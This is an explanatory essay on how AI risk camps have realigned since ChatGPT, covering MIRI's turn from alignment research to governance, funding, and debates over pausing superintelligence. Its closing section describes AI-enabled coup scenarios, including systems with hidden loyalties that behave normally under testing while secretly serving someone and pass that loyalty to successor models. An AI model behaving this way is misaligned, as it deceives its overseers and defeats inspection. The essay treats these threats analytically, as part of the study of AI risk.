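# How AI risk worldviews have realigned since ChatGPT

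## The camps when ChatGPT appeared, and how to tell convergence from hardening

People were already arguing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and many of them spoke of one another as camps. A member of a camp tended to hold a particular set of views about what the danger is, how soon it will come, whom to trust and what to do about it. Such a set of views is a *belief package*, and three of these packages recur in the debate.

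The *safety community* consists of researchers, funders and advocates who worry most about catastrophe from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. *Ethics researchers* study fairness, accountability and the social harms of AI already in use. Many publish at the conferences FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). *Accelerationists* believe that faster AI development is good and that most restraint on it does harm.

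The camps differ over the kinds of danger as well as their size. *Misalignment* means an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. *Misuse* means people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm. *Power concentration* means AI gives a small group lasting, unaccountable power over everyone else.

### The three packages in late 2022

About two weeks before ChatGPT's release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave students in Austin a talk titled *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He was new to the field, having spent five months at OpenAI on leave from quantum computing, and he told them he had learned that "AI ethics" and "AI alignment" (the safety community's name for preventing misalignment) are "two communities that despise each other". In his deliberately crude summary, ethics people worry that today's systems repeat the racism in their training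 data and that greedy companies will get richer on them, while alignment people worry that a superintelligent machine will kill everyone. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2022) had made the same distinction more calmly that August, in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. She found that both camps had teams in universities and at major AI companies, though somewhat fewer companies had alignment teams. Piper counted misuse and bias from training data among the harms of present systems, and treated more capable systems as a separate problem.

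The safety community's case had two steps, as the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) explains in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. The first was that people can, before very long, build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. The second was that unless the builders take great care, such a machine may have goals that clash with human welfare. Two older theses support the second step. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so an intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. The danger is an existential risk, which Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined in a March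 2022 talk as the risk of an event that could destroy humanity's entire future and potential.

Few in the camp expected this soon. Häggström recalls that as late as 2021 its members usually thought they had decades left, and that the most respected forecast, by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, had a median three decades away. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson says the "orthodox" wing had a shorter timeline and expected a few elite engineers to settle humanity's fate over the next decade or two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the danger for some twenty years, was at the pessimistic end. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises Yudkowsky's position that spring as the view that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work.

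The remedy was technical research. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay published three weeks after ChatGPT's release, reports that her colleagues had long dismissed the idea of actively slowing AI down. She lists several reasons, including that careful companies would fall behind reckless ones, that the whole world could hardly coordinate, and that regulators did not understand advanced AI well enough to regulate it. Grace cautions that she saw only part of a large community. Some of the community's money was already going into politics. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reports that Carrick Flynn, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran for Congress in Oregon with $11 million in support from a political action committee that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had set up.

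Ethics researchers started from harms that had already happened. In his 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls them "reformers" and lists some of their cases: policing systems that disproportionately harm people of colour, hiring software that marks down women's CVs, and contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. Such accounts treat the state both as the regulator that ought to restrain companies and as a user of the harmful systems. Relations with the companies were bad, and Timnit Gebru's departure from Google had come to symbolise that. She co-led its ethical-AI team until 2020, when, according to TIME, she refused to take her name off a paper about the biases of large language models. She says Google fired her; Google says she resigned. She later founded an independent institute for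 AI research.

The accelerationists are the hardest to describe as of 2022, because the texts that critics cite for their position mostly came later. Häggström names the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, citing pieces from 2023 for all three. He says they share a fear that excessive caution and overregulation will slow or stop progress toward human flourishing, so they want companies free to race ahead. They had no common forecast. The writer Molly White, in *Effective obfuscation*, says followers of "effective accelerationism", the movement's online wing, believe that a super-powerful general AI is imminent. The last column of the table therefore infers the accelerationists' 2022 views from later writings, and its entry on evidence is the least secure.

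| | Safety community | Ethics researchers | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Misalignment of very capable AI, up to human extinction | Discrimination, surveillance, exploitation of workers | Delay to AI's benefits |
| Expected timing | One to three decades | Already here | No common date; some expected general AI soon |
| Evidence trusted | Theoretical argument and forecasts; lately experiments on language models | Documented cases and the experience of people the systems harm | Past gains from technology |
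| Attitude to AI companies | Friendly, with many colleagues inside | Distrustful | Leave them free to compete |
| Attitude to the state | Doubtful of regulators and of coordination between countries | A needed regulator, and a user of harmful systems | An obstacle |
| Preferred remedy | Technical alignment research | Accountability, regulation, attention to those harmed | Build faster, with few rules |

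### Why the beliefs come bundled, and how a bundle breaks

Each camp's views are linked partly by logic. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the quarrel between safety and ethics to the probability each side gives to AI that people cannot control. Safety people generally think such AI will become possible if development continues, while ethics people think the chance is negligible or nil for the foreseeable future. A person's answer to that question goes a long way towards settling others, including how urgent the matter is, where money should go, which laws are proportionate, and even whether someone who warns of extinction is arguing in good faith. Moral premises reinforce the divide. Bristow and colleagues read the safety agenda as broadly utilitarian, aiming to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the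 ethics agenda as giving priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens.

Logic does not explain the whole set of views, however, because social ties also shaped views on strategy. People who thought AI might kill everyone were on good terms with the companies building it. The blogger Scott Alexander made fun of this in a post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried in August. He imagined oil companies and environmentalists as one "fossil fuel community" that goes to the same parties, and said that AI safety now worked like that. Grace found that people used these friendships as an argument against campaigning for slower progress, since it would betray friends whose goodwill might one day make a laboratory more careful.

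Shared funding also held people together. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, supplied the safety community with recruits and much of its funding. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* describes a close network of organisations, some of whose members worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. It notes that AI Impacts, which published Grace's essay, had received support from four bodies with ties to the movement. Ethics researchers came from other disciplines, such as the study of algorithmic bias and the sociology of science, and Bristow and colleagues report that many had struggled to get any funding. Aaronson also saw a political divide, putting almost all the ethics people on the left and describing alignment people as often centrists or libertarians.

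A set of beliefs held together by several things can separate in several ways. New evidence may change one belief but not the others. Aaronson had kept his distance from the safety community since about 2006. He did not dispute its premise, but he saw no experiments or rigorous mathematics that could show the community its mistakes. He changed his mind about whether the work could succeed after systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's text model, gave researchers something to experiment on. Funding may also fail. Bankman-Fried's fortune vanished within days in November 2022, along with the FTX Future Fund, which many projects had counted on. Or someone may notice that a premise and a remedy do not fit. Grace still feared extinction but dropped the rule against slowing AI down.

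Sometimes people who share a camp's name have disagreed all along. In a later exchange under the forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, one participant welcomed the break-up of a "conflationary alliance", by which he meant that people who wanted to prevent superintelligence, at least for a time, had shared a label with people who did not. Such a break-up can make an existing disagreement visible without anyone changing their beliefs.

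### Two standing complaints

The ethics researchers' main complaint, which predates ChatGPT, was that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. In 2019 the historian of technology David C. Brock wrote of "wishful worries", problems that would be pleasant to have compared with "the actual agonies of the present". Schneier cites the phrase as a judgement on fears of extinction, as do Bristow and colleagues. The complaint is partly about motive, that companies gain when regulators focus on an imaginary machine and overlook wages, data and surveillance. It is also that attention and money spent on one worry are lost to the other.

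The part about quantity is an empirical claim, and Häggström shows that it assumes safety and ethics share a fixed pool of attention. If they do, every newspaper column about extinction takes one away from ethics. But if alarm about extinction brings ten new columns on AI, and two of them deal with discrimination, ethics gains two. Reasoning alone can't settle which case is real, and researchers later ran experiments on the public to find out. The part about motive is harder to test, since a company may profit from a warning that is true.

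The safety side complained that ethics proposals are too diffuse to act on. Häggström's list of ethics topics runs from bias and deepfakes to copyright, privacy and the carbon footprint of training, and Bristow and colleagues say that the stereotypical ethics researcher traces all these problems to society, so a programmer who asks what to change gets no single answer. Yet the complaint left little trace in print before ChatGPT. Häggström set out to describe a symmetrical quarrel and found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. In his experience, safety people hardly ever objected to the ethics work itself but were annoyed at being told to stop talking. But he belongs to the safety side, and Bristow and colleagues record ethics researchers' reports of being belittled, along with a safety argument that fixing bias alone would be like moving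 the deck chairs on the Titanic.

That last argument is about priority, not whether a proposal is usable. The safety community was poorly placed to criticize others on usability. Aaronson had earlier raised that objection against it, asking what it wanted him to do if he agreed about the danger. Ethics researchers could at least point to a rejected job application and name the company responsible.

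### The objection that the camps are a caricature

Bristow and colleagues call the division between "Ethics" and "Alignment" a false binary, and describe the stereotypes of the two camps only to challenge them. They also argue that the vocabulary is loaded. In their view, "near-term" makes discrimination sound like a passing problem and its critics sound short-sighted, while reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased police system doesn't endanger anyone.

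Their main argument is that people differ on many questions, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies threatens democracy, and whether open models, which anyone may download, are a serious risk. The answers may correlate with the two stereotypes, but many people hold combinations that fit neither. There are also more than two groups, including security professionals, the open-source community, regulators and people in poorer countries. A map of American AI politics in 2026 has six factions. The supposed opponents also agree on a good deal, including the need for robust regulation and a suspicion that technology companies do not take responsibility seriously.

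The objection counts against most descriptions of 2022, including the table above. Aaronson, Grace, Alexander and Häggström were all in or near the safety community, so our picture of that year's ethics researchers comes largely from outsiders. Bristow and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they worked mainly from press articles, blogs and social media. These sources show what the loudest people say about one another, but not how many people hold a whole package. Bristow and colleagues do not deny that packages exist, and they concede that the camps really do differ over uncontrollable AI and in their values and disciplines.

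They worry most about what political scientists call ideological sorting, in which opinions that once varied freely settle into mutually exclusive groups. Sorting removes the people they call "surprising validators", who make the other side easier to understand by publicly agreeing with it about something. In a conference abstract of the same work, Bristow and colleagues extend the warning to the tension between accelerationists and the cautious. Because sorting is a matter of degree, it can be measured.

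### Four measures

Whether the camps have converged since 2022 depends on what one measures. *Distance between beliefs* is the gap between two camps' typical answers to the same question. A fair comparison over time requires asking the question in the same words at two dates, preferably to the same people, because a camp's average also moves when people join who never held the old view.

*Bundling* is how well one belief predicts another across everyone in the debate. A correlation measures it on a scale from −1 to 1. Knowing a person's view of extinction doesn't help predict their view of discrimination when the correlation is 0, but lets you predict it almost exactly when the correlation is near −1 or 1.

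*Working ties* are co-authorships, joint projects and shared workplaces between members of different camps. Researchers can compare these with the ties inside each camp; the share of ties that stay inside is called homophily. *Joint action* is public support for the same letter, bill or candidate.

Camps converge when they move towards each other on any of these, and harden when they move apart or grow more hostile. With three camps, there are three pairs to watch. Häggström points out that people have proposed every possible alliance of two against one. He wants safety and ethics to unite against the accelerationists, and in the version of his essay published as a book chapter in 2026, he attributes their conflict mostly to misunderstandings. But in a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist LeCun and the ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell argued together, against two safety advocates,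 that extinction from AI is not a real risk. And the philosopher Émile Torres sees safety people and accelerationists as closely related, with common origins in movements that look forward to superintelligence.

The measures can give different results. In an invented example, two safety researchers and two ethics researchers each rate two dangers from 0 to 10.

| | Extinction | Discrimination | Discrimination, altered ratings |
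|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher A | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Safety researcher B | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Ethics researcher C | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Ethics researcher D | 1 | 9 | 7 |

The safety pair rate extinction 8 on average and the ethics pair rate it 2, a distance of 6. For discrimination, the safety pair average 4 and the ethics pair 8, a distance of 4. The two original sets of ratings have a correlation of −0.99, so bundling is almost complete. At first, the safety pair want more alignment research and no new law, while the ethics pair want a ban on automated hiring.

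A year later, a legislator proposes a bill requiring large AI companies to admit outside auditors and report serious incidents. The safety pair support it because an auditor might catch a system that deceives its operators, and the ethics pair because an auditor might catch one that discriminates against women. All four sign a letter in its favour, but they would still give the same ratings as before. Joint action has increased from zero, while distance and bundling are unchanged.

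Suppose also that the two pairs used to write three of their ten papers a year together, but after a quarrel over who deserves credit for the bill, they write only one together. Their working ties have then hardened in the same year that their joint action converged.

Bundling can also change by itself. If the extinction ratings stay the same and the last column replaces the discrimination ratings, each pair's average is the same as before, so neither distance changes. But within each pair, the person who worries more about extinction now also worries more about discrimination, and the correlation across all four people weakens from −0.99 to −0.71. The share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for falls from 98 percent to half.

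## Strategy documents: the safety community turns to governance

In the year after Grace's essay, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the safety community's oldest organisations, also dropped the rule against slowing AI down, and went further than she had. The nonprofit, based in Berkeley, California, had spent most of two decades looking for a technical way to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In January 2024 it announced that it would now put policy and public communication first, aiming to get governments to stop anyone from building such AI. MIRI explains itself to donors and supporters at unusual length, so its strategy papers describe in detail how it came to put governance ahead of research.

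MIRI had reversed itself before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, a project that would now be called accelerationist. As MIRI recalls in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment.

### How MIRI came to favour a shutdown

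The argument in the January 2024 update rests on four claims, and MIRI had revised only some of them.

| Claim | MIRI's view before ChatGPT | MIRI's view in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence built without a solution to alignment would very likely kill everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Builders may be only a few years away | Yes | Yes, and they may need few further breakthroughs |
| Alignment research could finish in time | The main hope until 2020, then a faint one | Very unlikely |
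| Governments could agree to stop | Less likely than a technical solution | Unlikely, but the best chance left |

The turn to governance began with a loss of hope in research, well before ChatGPT. In December 2020, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) says it began to scale back its alignment programme at about that time. It then spent two years looking for a more promising plan. MIRI thought most alignment researchers were working on questions that missed the central difficulty, or were assuming the difficulty away.

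GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and its successor GPT-4 were better than some MIRI staff had expected. These staff already thought dangerous AI might be close, so the main change was that they now thought building it might take few new ideas or none. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on how long artificial general intelligence would take to arrive. The median answer was nine years, and the mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one answer of 52.

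The other effect was on the public. MIRI had long thought a worldwide ban would be so hard to enact and enforce that even a technical solution seemed more likely. In March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, responding to that month's open letter calling for a six-month pause. It was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that listed extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Late in the year, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, was one of the guests, and wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

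Bourgon calls policy work "very unlikely to save us" and every other plan he knows of less likely still. Once hope for research had sunk, a modest rise in hope for politics was enough to favor policy work. MIRI changed its remedy and its attitude to the state but kept its account of the danger and its view that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy.

The new remedy looks more like the regulation that ethics researchers had long asked for. But Yudkowsky told the news site Semafor that the two causes, keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly, need different names. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* included the remark.

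That same month, MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, stated the aim more bluntly in MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*: to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Until they are ready, she wants governments and companies to install an "off-switch", meaning procedures and controls on computing power that would let them halt dangerous work as soon as they decide to. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She declined because legislators trade concessions, and she expected this to weaken a strong law until it was ineffective. She thinks they will pass and enforce a strong law only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

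Yudkowsky and Soares took this message to a wide audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI using anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and MIRI (2025), in an appeal to donors, names endorsers as far apart as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Journalists tended either to call it essential reading or to dismiss it. MIRI reports that its meetings with policymakers became more productive and that members of Congress said the book had influenced them. MIRI is assessing its own campaign here, and it thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence.

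### What the turn looks like in staff and money

At the start of 2024, MIRI had two people working on communications, one of whom had largely done the job alone since 2014. By the end of 2025 it had about seven, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. Its technical governance team, which works on how regulators could verify and enforce limits on AI, also began with two people, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) gave a target of five to eight by the end of that year. Some commenters on MIRI's forum post of the strategy update had wondered whether people recruited for technical skill could take up politics, but MIRI largely hired other people for that work.

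The total budget changed much less. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, peaking in 2020, when its staff was largest. In 2025, the year of the book, it expected to spend about $7.1 million, less than at its research peak, though on different work. Its central projection for 2026 was $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which now includes most of the governance work.

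MIRI had warned in 2024 that it didn't know whether people who had paid for alignment research would pay for politics. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million in December 2025, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it. The combined $3.4 million was 57 percent of the $6 million target. Returning donors supplied 62 percent of the individual gifts by value, so many old supporters did accept the new strategy. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, together about seven times as much as the 350 donors had given.

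Moskovitz is also the main funder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the safety community, but MIRI lists the $10 million under his own name. The donation is therefore good evidence that a leading donor was willing to back the turn to governance, but only weak evidence of how Coefficient Giving divides its grants between research and governance. Other organisations were seeking governance money too. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* asked for $3.9 million, partly for work against AI-enabled coups, in which a small group would use advanced AI to seize or keep state power.

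None of these figures measures results. When potential donors asked what evidence supported the strategy, a MIRI employee answered that the organization was looking for people who would fund several unusual projects, each with a small chance of working, without exhaustive justification for each.

### Declared reasons, private beliefs and people who left

An organisation's strategy papers are evidence of the reasons it was willing to give in public, but they are less reliable evidence of when it changed its mind. In his written statement for the Senate forum, dated 29 November 2023, Bourgon (2023) still described MIRI as a research nonprofit that studies "the technical challenges" of making smarter-than-human AI safe. Weeks later he told supporters that MIRI had shifted its strategy during 2023. The history on MIRI's website dates the start of a "major pivot" to 2020. Perhaps leaders lost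 hope in 2020, moved staff in 2023 and changed the standard description last. But anyone who dates the change from a single document could be three years out.

The papers also reflect the leadership's views. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed in a footnote to the 2024 update. She thought research remained MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and that careful technical arguments aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She did not expect much success with regulation in the following one to three years.

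MIRI's Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory of how reasoning systems pursue goals, left altogether at the end of June 2024. MIRI told newsletter readers that the leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or sponsoring it as a separate group, before deciding on "parting ways". Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more directly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" it. After a departure like this, the remaining staff agree more with the organisation's new strategy, even if nobody has changed their mind.

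Duleba says that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with MIRI in private and say a "watered-down version" in public. Outsiders cannot check this claim directly, but later events give it some support. When MIRI sought endorsements for the book, it expected that few people who took extinction seriously would say so under such a blunt title. MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* says this was perhaps much less true than its writer had thought.

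Company staff became more outspoken in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes two Anthropic researchers who spoke up after him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If staff had held these views for years, a surge in public statements in 2026 would reflect greater candour rather than growing alarm.

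### Other routes into governance

Much of the community's governance work focuses on measures short of a shutdown. One approach combines evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things, with company safety frameworks, which set out in advance what the developer will do if it can. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish such frameworks, including thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had reduced it. MIRI's governance team examined the limitations of these policies in some of its first work.

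By autumn 2026 the discussion had moved to placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that technology leaders signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House. It encouraged them to finish arranging those placements and allowed them to agree on safety standards with one another. The phrase "morally binding" suggests that the accord had little legal force.

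Some safety researchers joined government institutes that test AI. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Such hires give a government expertise it lacked, but their work depends on political goodwill. Zvi wrote at the start of October 2026 that the White House was cutting off the UK's AI Security Institute, and two weeks later, in *AI #190*, that the institute had regained access.

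A third group focuses on computing power, or compute. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track more easily than ideas. California's SB 1047 would have required testing and monitoring of models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The state senate passed the bill in 2024, but the governor later vetoed it. MIRI's governance team also made training compute central to a draft treaty.

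In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to halt dangerous AI advances while letting people keep the safe applications they already have. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says the agreement would limit the scale of training and restrict certain research. A limit on scale alone would weaken over time, since better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation. Restricting research addresses this but makes the treaty more intrusive, because inspectors can't check research by counting chips.

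Lobbyists and protesters apply pressure more directly. MIRI left demonstrations to others, although some of its staff join them as individuals. In November 2026, Zvi pointed readers of *AI #195* to a protest at Anthropic that day. ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit, has given congressional offices of both parties a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI development alone. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with the same aim on 8 September 2026, according to ControlAI's Andrea Miotti (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

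### Build it carefully, or do not build it

Evaluators and company frameworks can make a developer more careful, but by themselves they don't settle whether anyone should build superintelligence. In the 2025 forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divided the community into two camps on that question. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and wants its own company or country to build it first and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. Tegmark says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those that keep a medicine off the market until independent experts have approved it.

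His evidence is two public statements. Members of both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. Tegmark invited the chief executives of every leading American AI company to sign the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and none did. But signatures don't always reflect what people believe. Someone at one of the companies told him they would have signed if they had not feared for their career.

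One reader replied that most of the money, power and influence in effective altruism sat in Camp A, which was why he no longer really thought of himself as part of the movement. Another answered with a poll of users of the movement's forum. Of 39 voters, 13 percent never wanted artificial general intelligence, 26 percent wanted some form of pause now, and 21 percent wanted one if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached. Another 31 percent preferred other regulation, and only 5 percent wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The first reader pointed out that the voters included no large donors and nobody from Open Philanthropy. Both could be right, since a movement's funders and its ordinary members may disagree. But a poll of 39 volunteers is too small to show more than disagreement among the members.

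People in both camps fear extinction, as Hubinger's estimate shows, and much of their disagreement is about whether others would join a pause. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt took this as a reason for governments to act, because companies showed no sign of stopping by themselves. Zvi suggests asking people first whether they would ideally want a pause, and only then how to get one. On the first question, Hassabis is closer to Camp B than one might expect of the head of an AI company.

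The camps also disagree about the value of a lead in AI. In August 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, passed on a list of ideas for governing AI that automates AI research (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*). One was to extend the American lead to give the country more time to manage the risk. Two years earlier, MIRI's Rob Bensinger had argued that the United States should not race at all and should instead lead an international alliance to halt progress. Careful builders see a lead as time they can use for safety work, while their critics expect rivals to respond by speeding up. But the list also includes preparation for international cooperation and technology for verifying what AI developers do. MIRI needs both for its treaty, so the two sides can work on some of the same tools while disagreeing about how to use them.

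The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace" AI development. MIRI counted more than a thousand company employees who supported calls for a potential slowdown. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed talk of pacing at the United Nations but said the situation was urgent and needed practical solutions. Miotti rejected the idea, arguing that developing superintelligence more slowly would lead to the same outcome. By late November, critics were accusing Anthropic of "Handoverism", a plan that ends with people handing power to AI. Zvi, in *AI #196*, thought the company had no plan and reported that Amodei replied at length.

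### The case against the turn

Some of the earliest objections came from people who shared MIRI's fears. One reader of the 2024 update thought MIRI had given up on research too soon. The reader estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Physicists spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein dropped the assumption that had misled them. On this view, the field needed more people starting from different ideas, and a general turn to policy would leave it with fewer.

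When the Agent Foundations team left, another reader asked what a pause would be for if MIRI no longer supported the people who might use it. A third proposed judging the strategy by the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain useful insights. By that measure, a campaign that wins four years but halves the rate of insight does no better than one that wins two years and doesn't slow research. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but had too little hope in the kind the team did. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should instead use the time to find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter humans who result.

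Another worry was that if alignment research made visible progress in the next few years, or seemed to, MIRI might lose the public's trust and be unable to warn about anything else. A respondent from MIRI's side replied that it should say what it believes, and that people ought to trust it less if it proves wrong. He granted that without the premise that alignment will not be solved in time, he would be much less keen on government intervention. The case for turning to governance therefore depends heavily on a technical forecast that many other alignment researchers dispute.

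Critics outside the safety community say talk of extinction harms the policy debate. Miotti had argued in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no technical solution was in sight. A reply, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, argues that fears of extinction have no realistic basis and may drown out "more sober public deliberation" about testing and standards. It adds that a ban could lead to deaths, since an AI able to design a deadly virus might also help to design a universal vaccine. Miotti answers that his bill covers only superintelligence, not AI for science and defence. That meets the objection only if legislators can define superintelligence before a developer builds it, and the two sides still disagree about whether it would be dangerous.

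The political objection is that blunt campaigning provokes a backlash against everyone who works on safety. In June 2024 a reader of MIRI's newsletter predicted that if MIRI kept neglecting informed sceptics, they would stop arguing with it and start telling outsiders that it wasn't credible. He could imagine one of them testifying in Congress against a shutdown. Another reader thought MIRI's time was better spent on policymakers who had not yet formed a view. Duleba had already accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations in the short term by being blunt, in return for a reputation for plain speaking.

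In October 2026 Zvi, in *AI #189*, described a campaign of personal attacks on anyone associated with AI safety, with effective altruism as the main target. He believes it was meant to cause "negative polarization", in which people reject a position because they dislike those who hold it. Zvi is a partisan in this dispute, and his account does not show that MIRI's turn caused the attacks. They came while safety concerns were gaining support after Coxon's resignation, and by his description they targeted advocates of every kind of safety work, including people who had never asked for a ban. Opponents may have been reacting to the community's growing influence rather than to its bluntest members. Support for a ban was also still bipartisan. Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

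## Agendas and arguments: coups and concentrated power become a safety concern

MIRI fears an AI that nobody can control. In 2025 other members of the safety community began writing about the danger that people who can control AI may use it to take power over everyone else. Ethics researchers had long criticised the power of AI companies, so the two camps might share this concern.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observed that discussion of large-scale AI risk had mostly dealt with two scenarios, one in which someone deliberately uses AI for a cyberattack or a new bioweapon, and one in which a misaligned system acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage. A general who orders obedient AI systems to occupy the capital is also misusing AI, but the usual defence against misuse is to keep dangerous models away from outsiders, which doesn't stop an insider who already has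 access to them.

### The coup argument, premise by premise

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the case in April 2025 in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought. Their argument can be laid out in five steps:

1. Seizing a state, and keeping hold of it, has always required many people to cooperate.
2. Those people can refuse, which limits what a small group can do.
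3. AI systems could become able to do their work.
4. A small group could control those systems, by building them to obey a leader, by hiding loyalties in them, or by keeping the best capabilities to itself.
5. That group could then seize power with hardly anyone else's help.

The premise about cooperation is the best supported. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can question or refuse orders. Large undertakings of any kind have also needed large workforces. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million. Coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, but they succeeded by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene, and human soldiers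 can always decide to intervene anyway.

Forecasts of when AI could replace all these people depend on how the question is asked. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but when asked about automating all human occupations, they gave the same chance by 2116. A coup would require only AI good enough to replace soldiers, intelligence analysts and the engineers who maintain the AI, which could happen well before AI replaces nurses or plumbers.

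The paper adds most to older worries about autocrats with machines in the fourth step. "Loyalty" here describes behaviour, so a system is loyal to a person if it consistently serves that person's instructions or aims. In the simplest case, a government openly trains its military AI to obey the head of state or another official rather than the law. This requires no tampering, because the flaw is already in the command structure.

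Hidden loyalties work more like espionage. A company executive or a foreign agent arranges for a system to behave normally in tests and daily use while it secretly serves someone else's ends. Inspectors may miss the loyalty if the company's AI is much more sophisticated than anything they have. AI systems also increasingly help build their successors, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach a system that an army or ministry installs.

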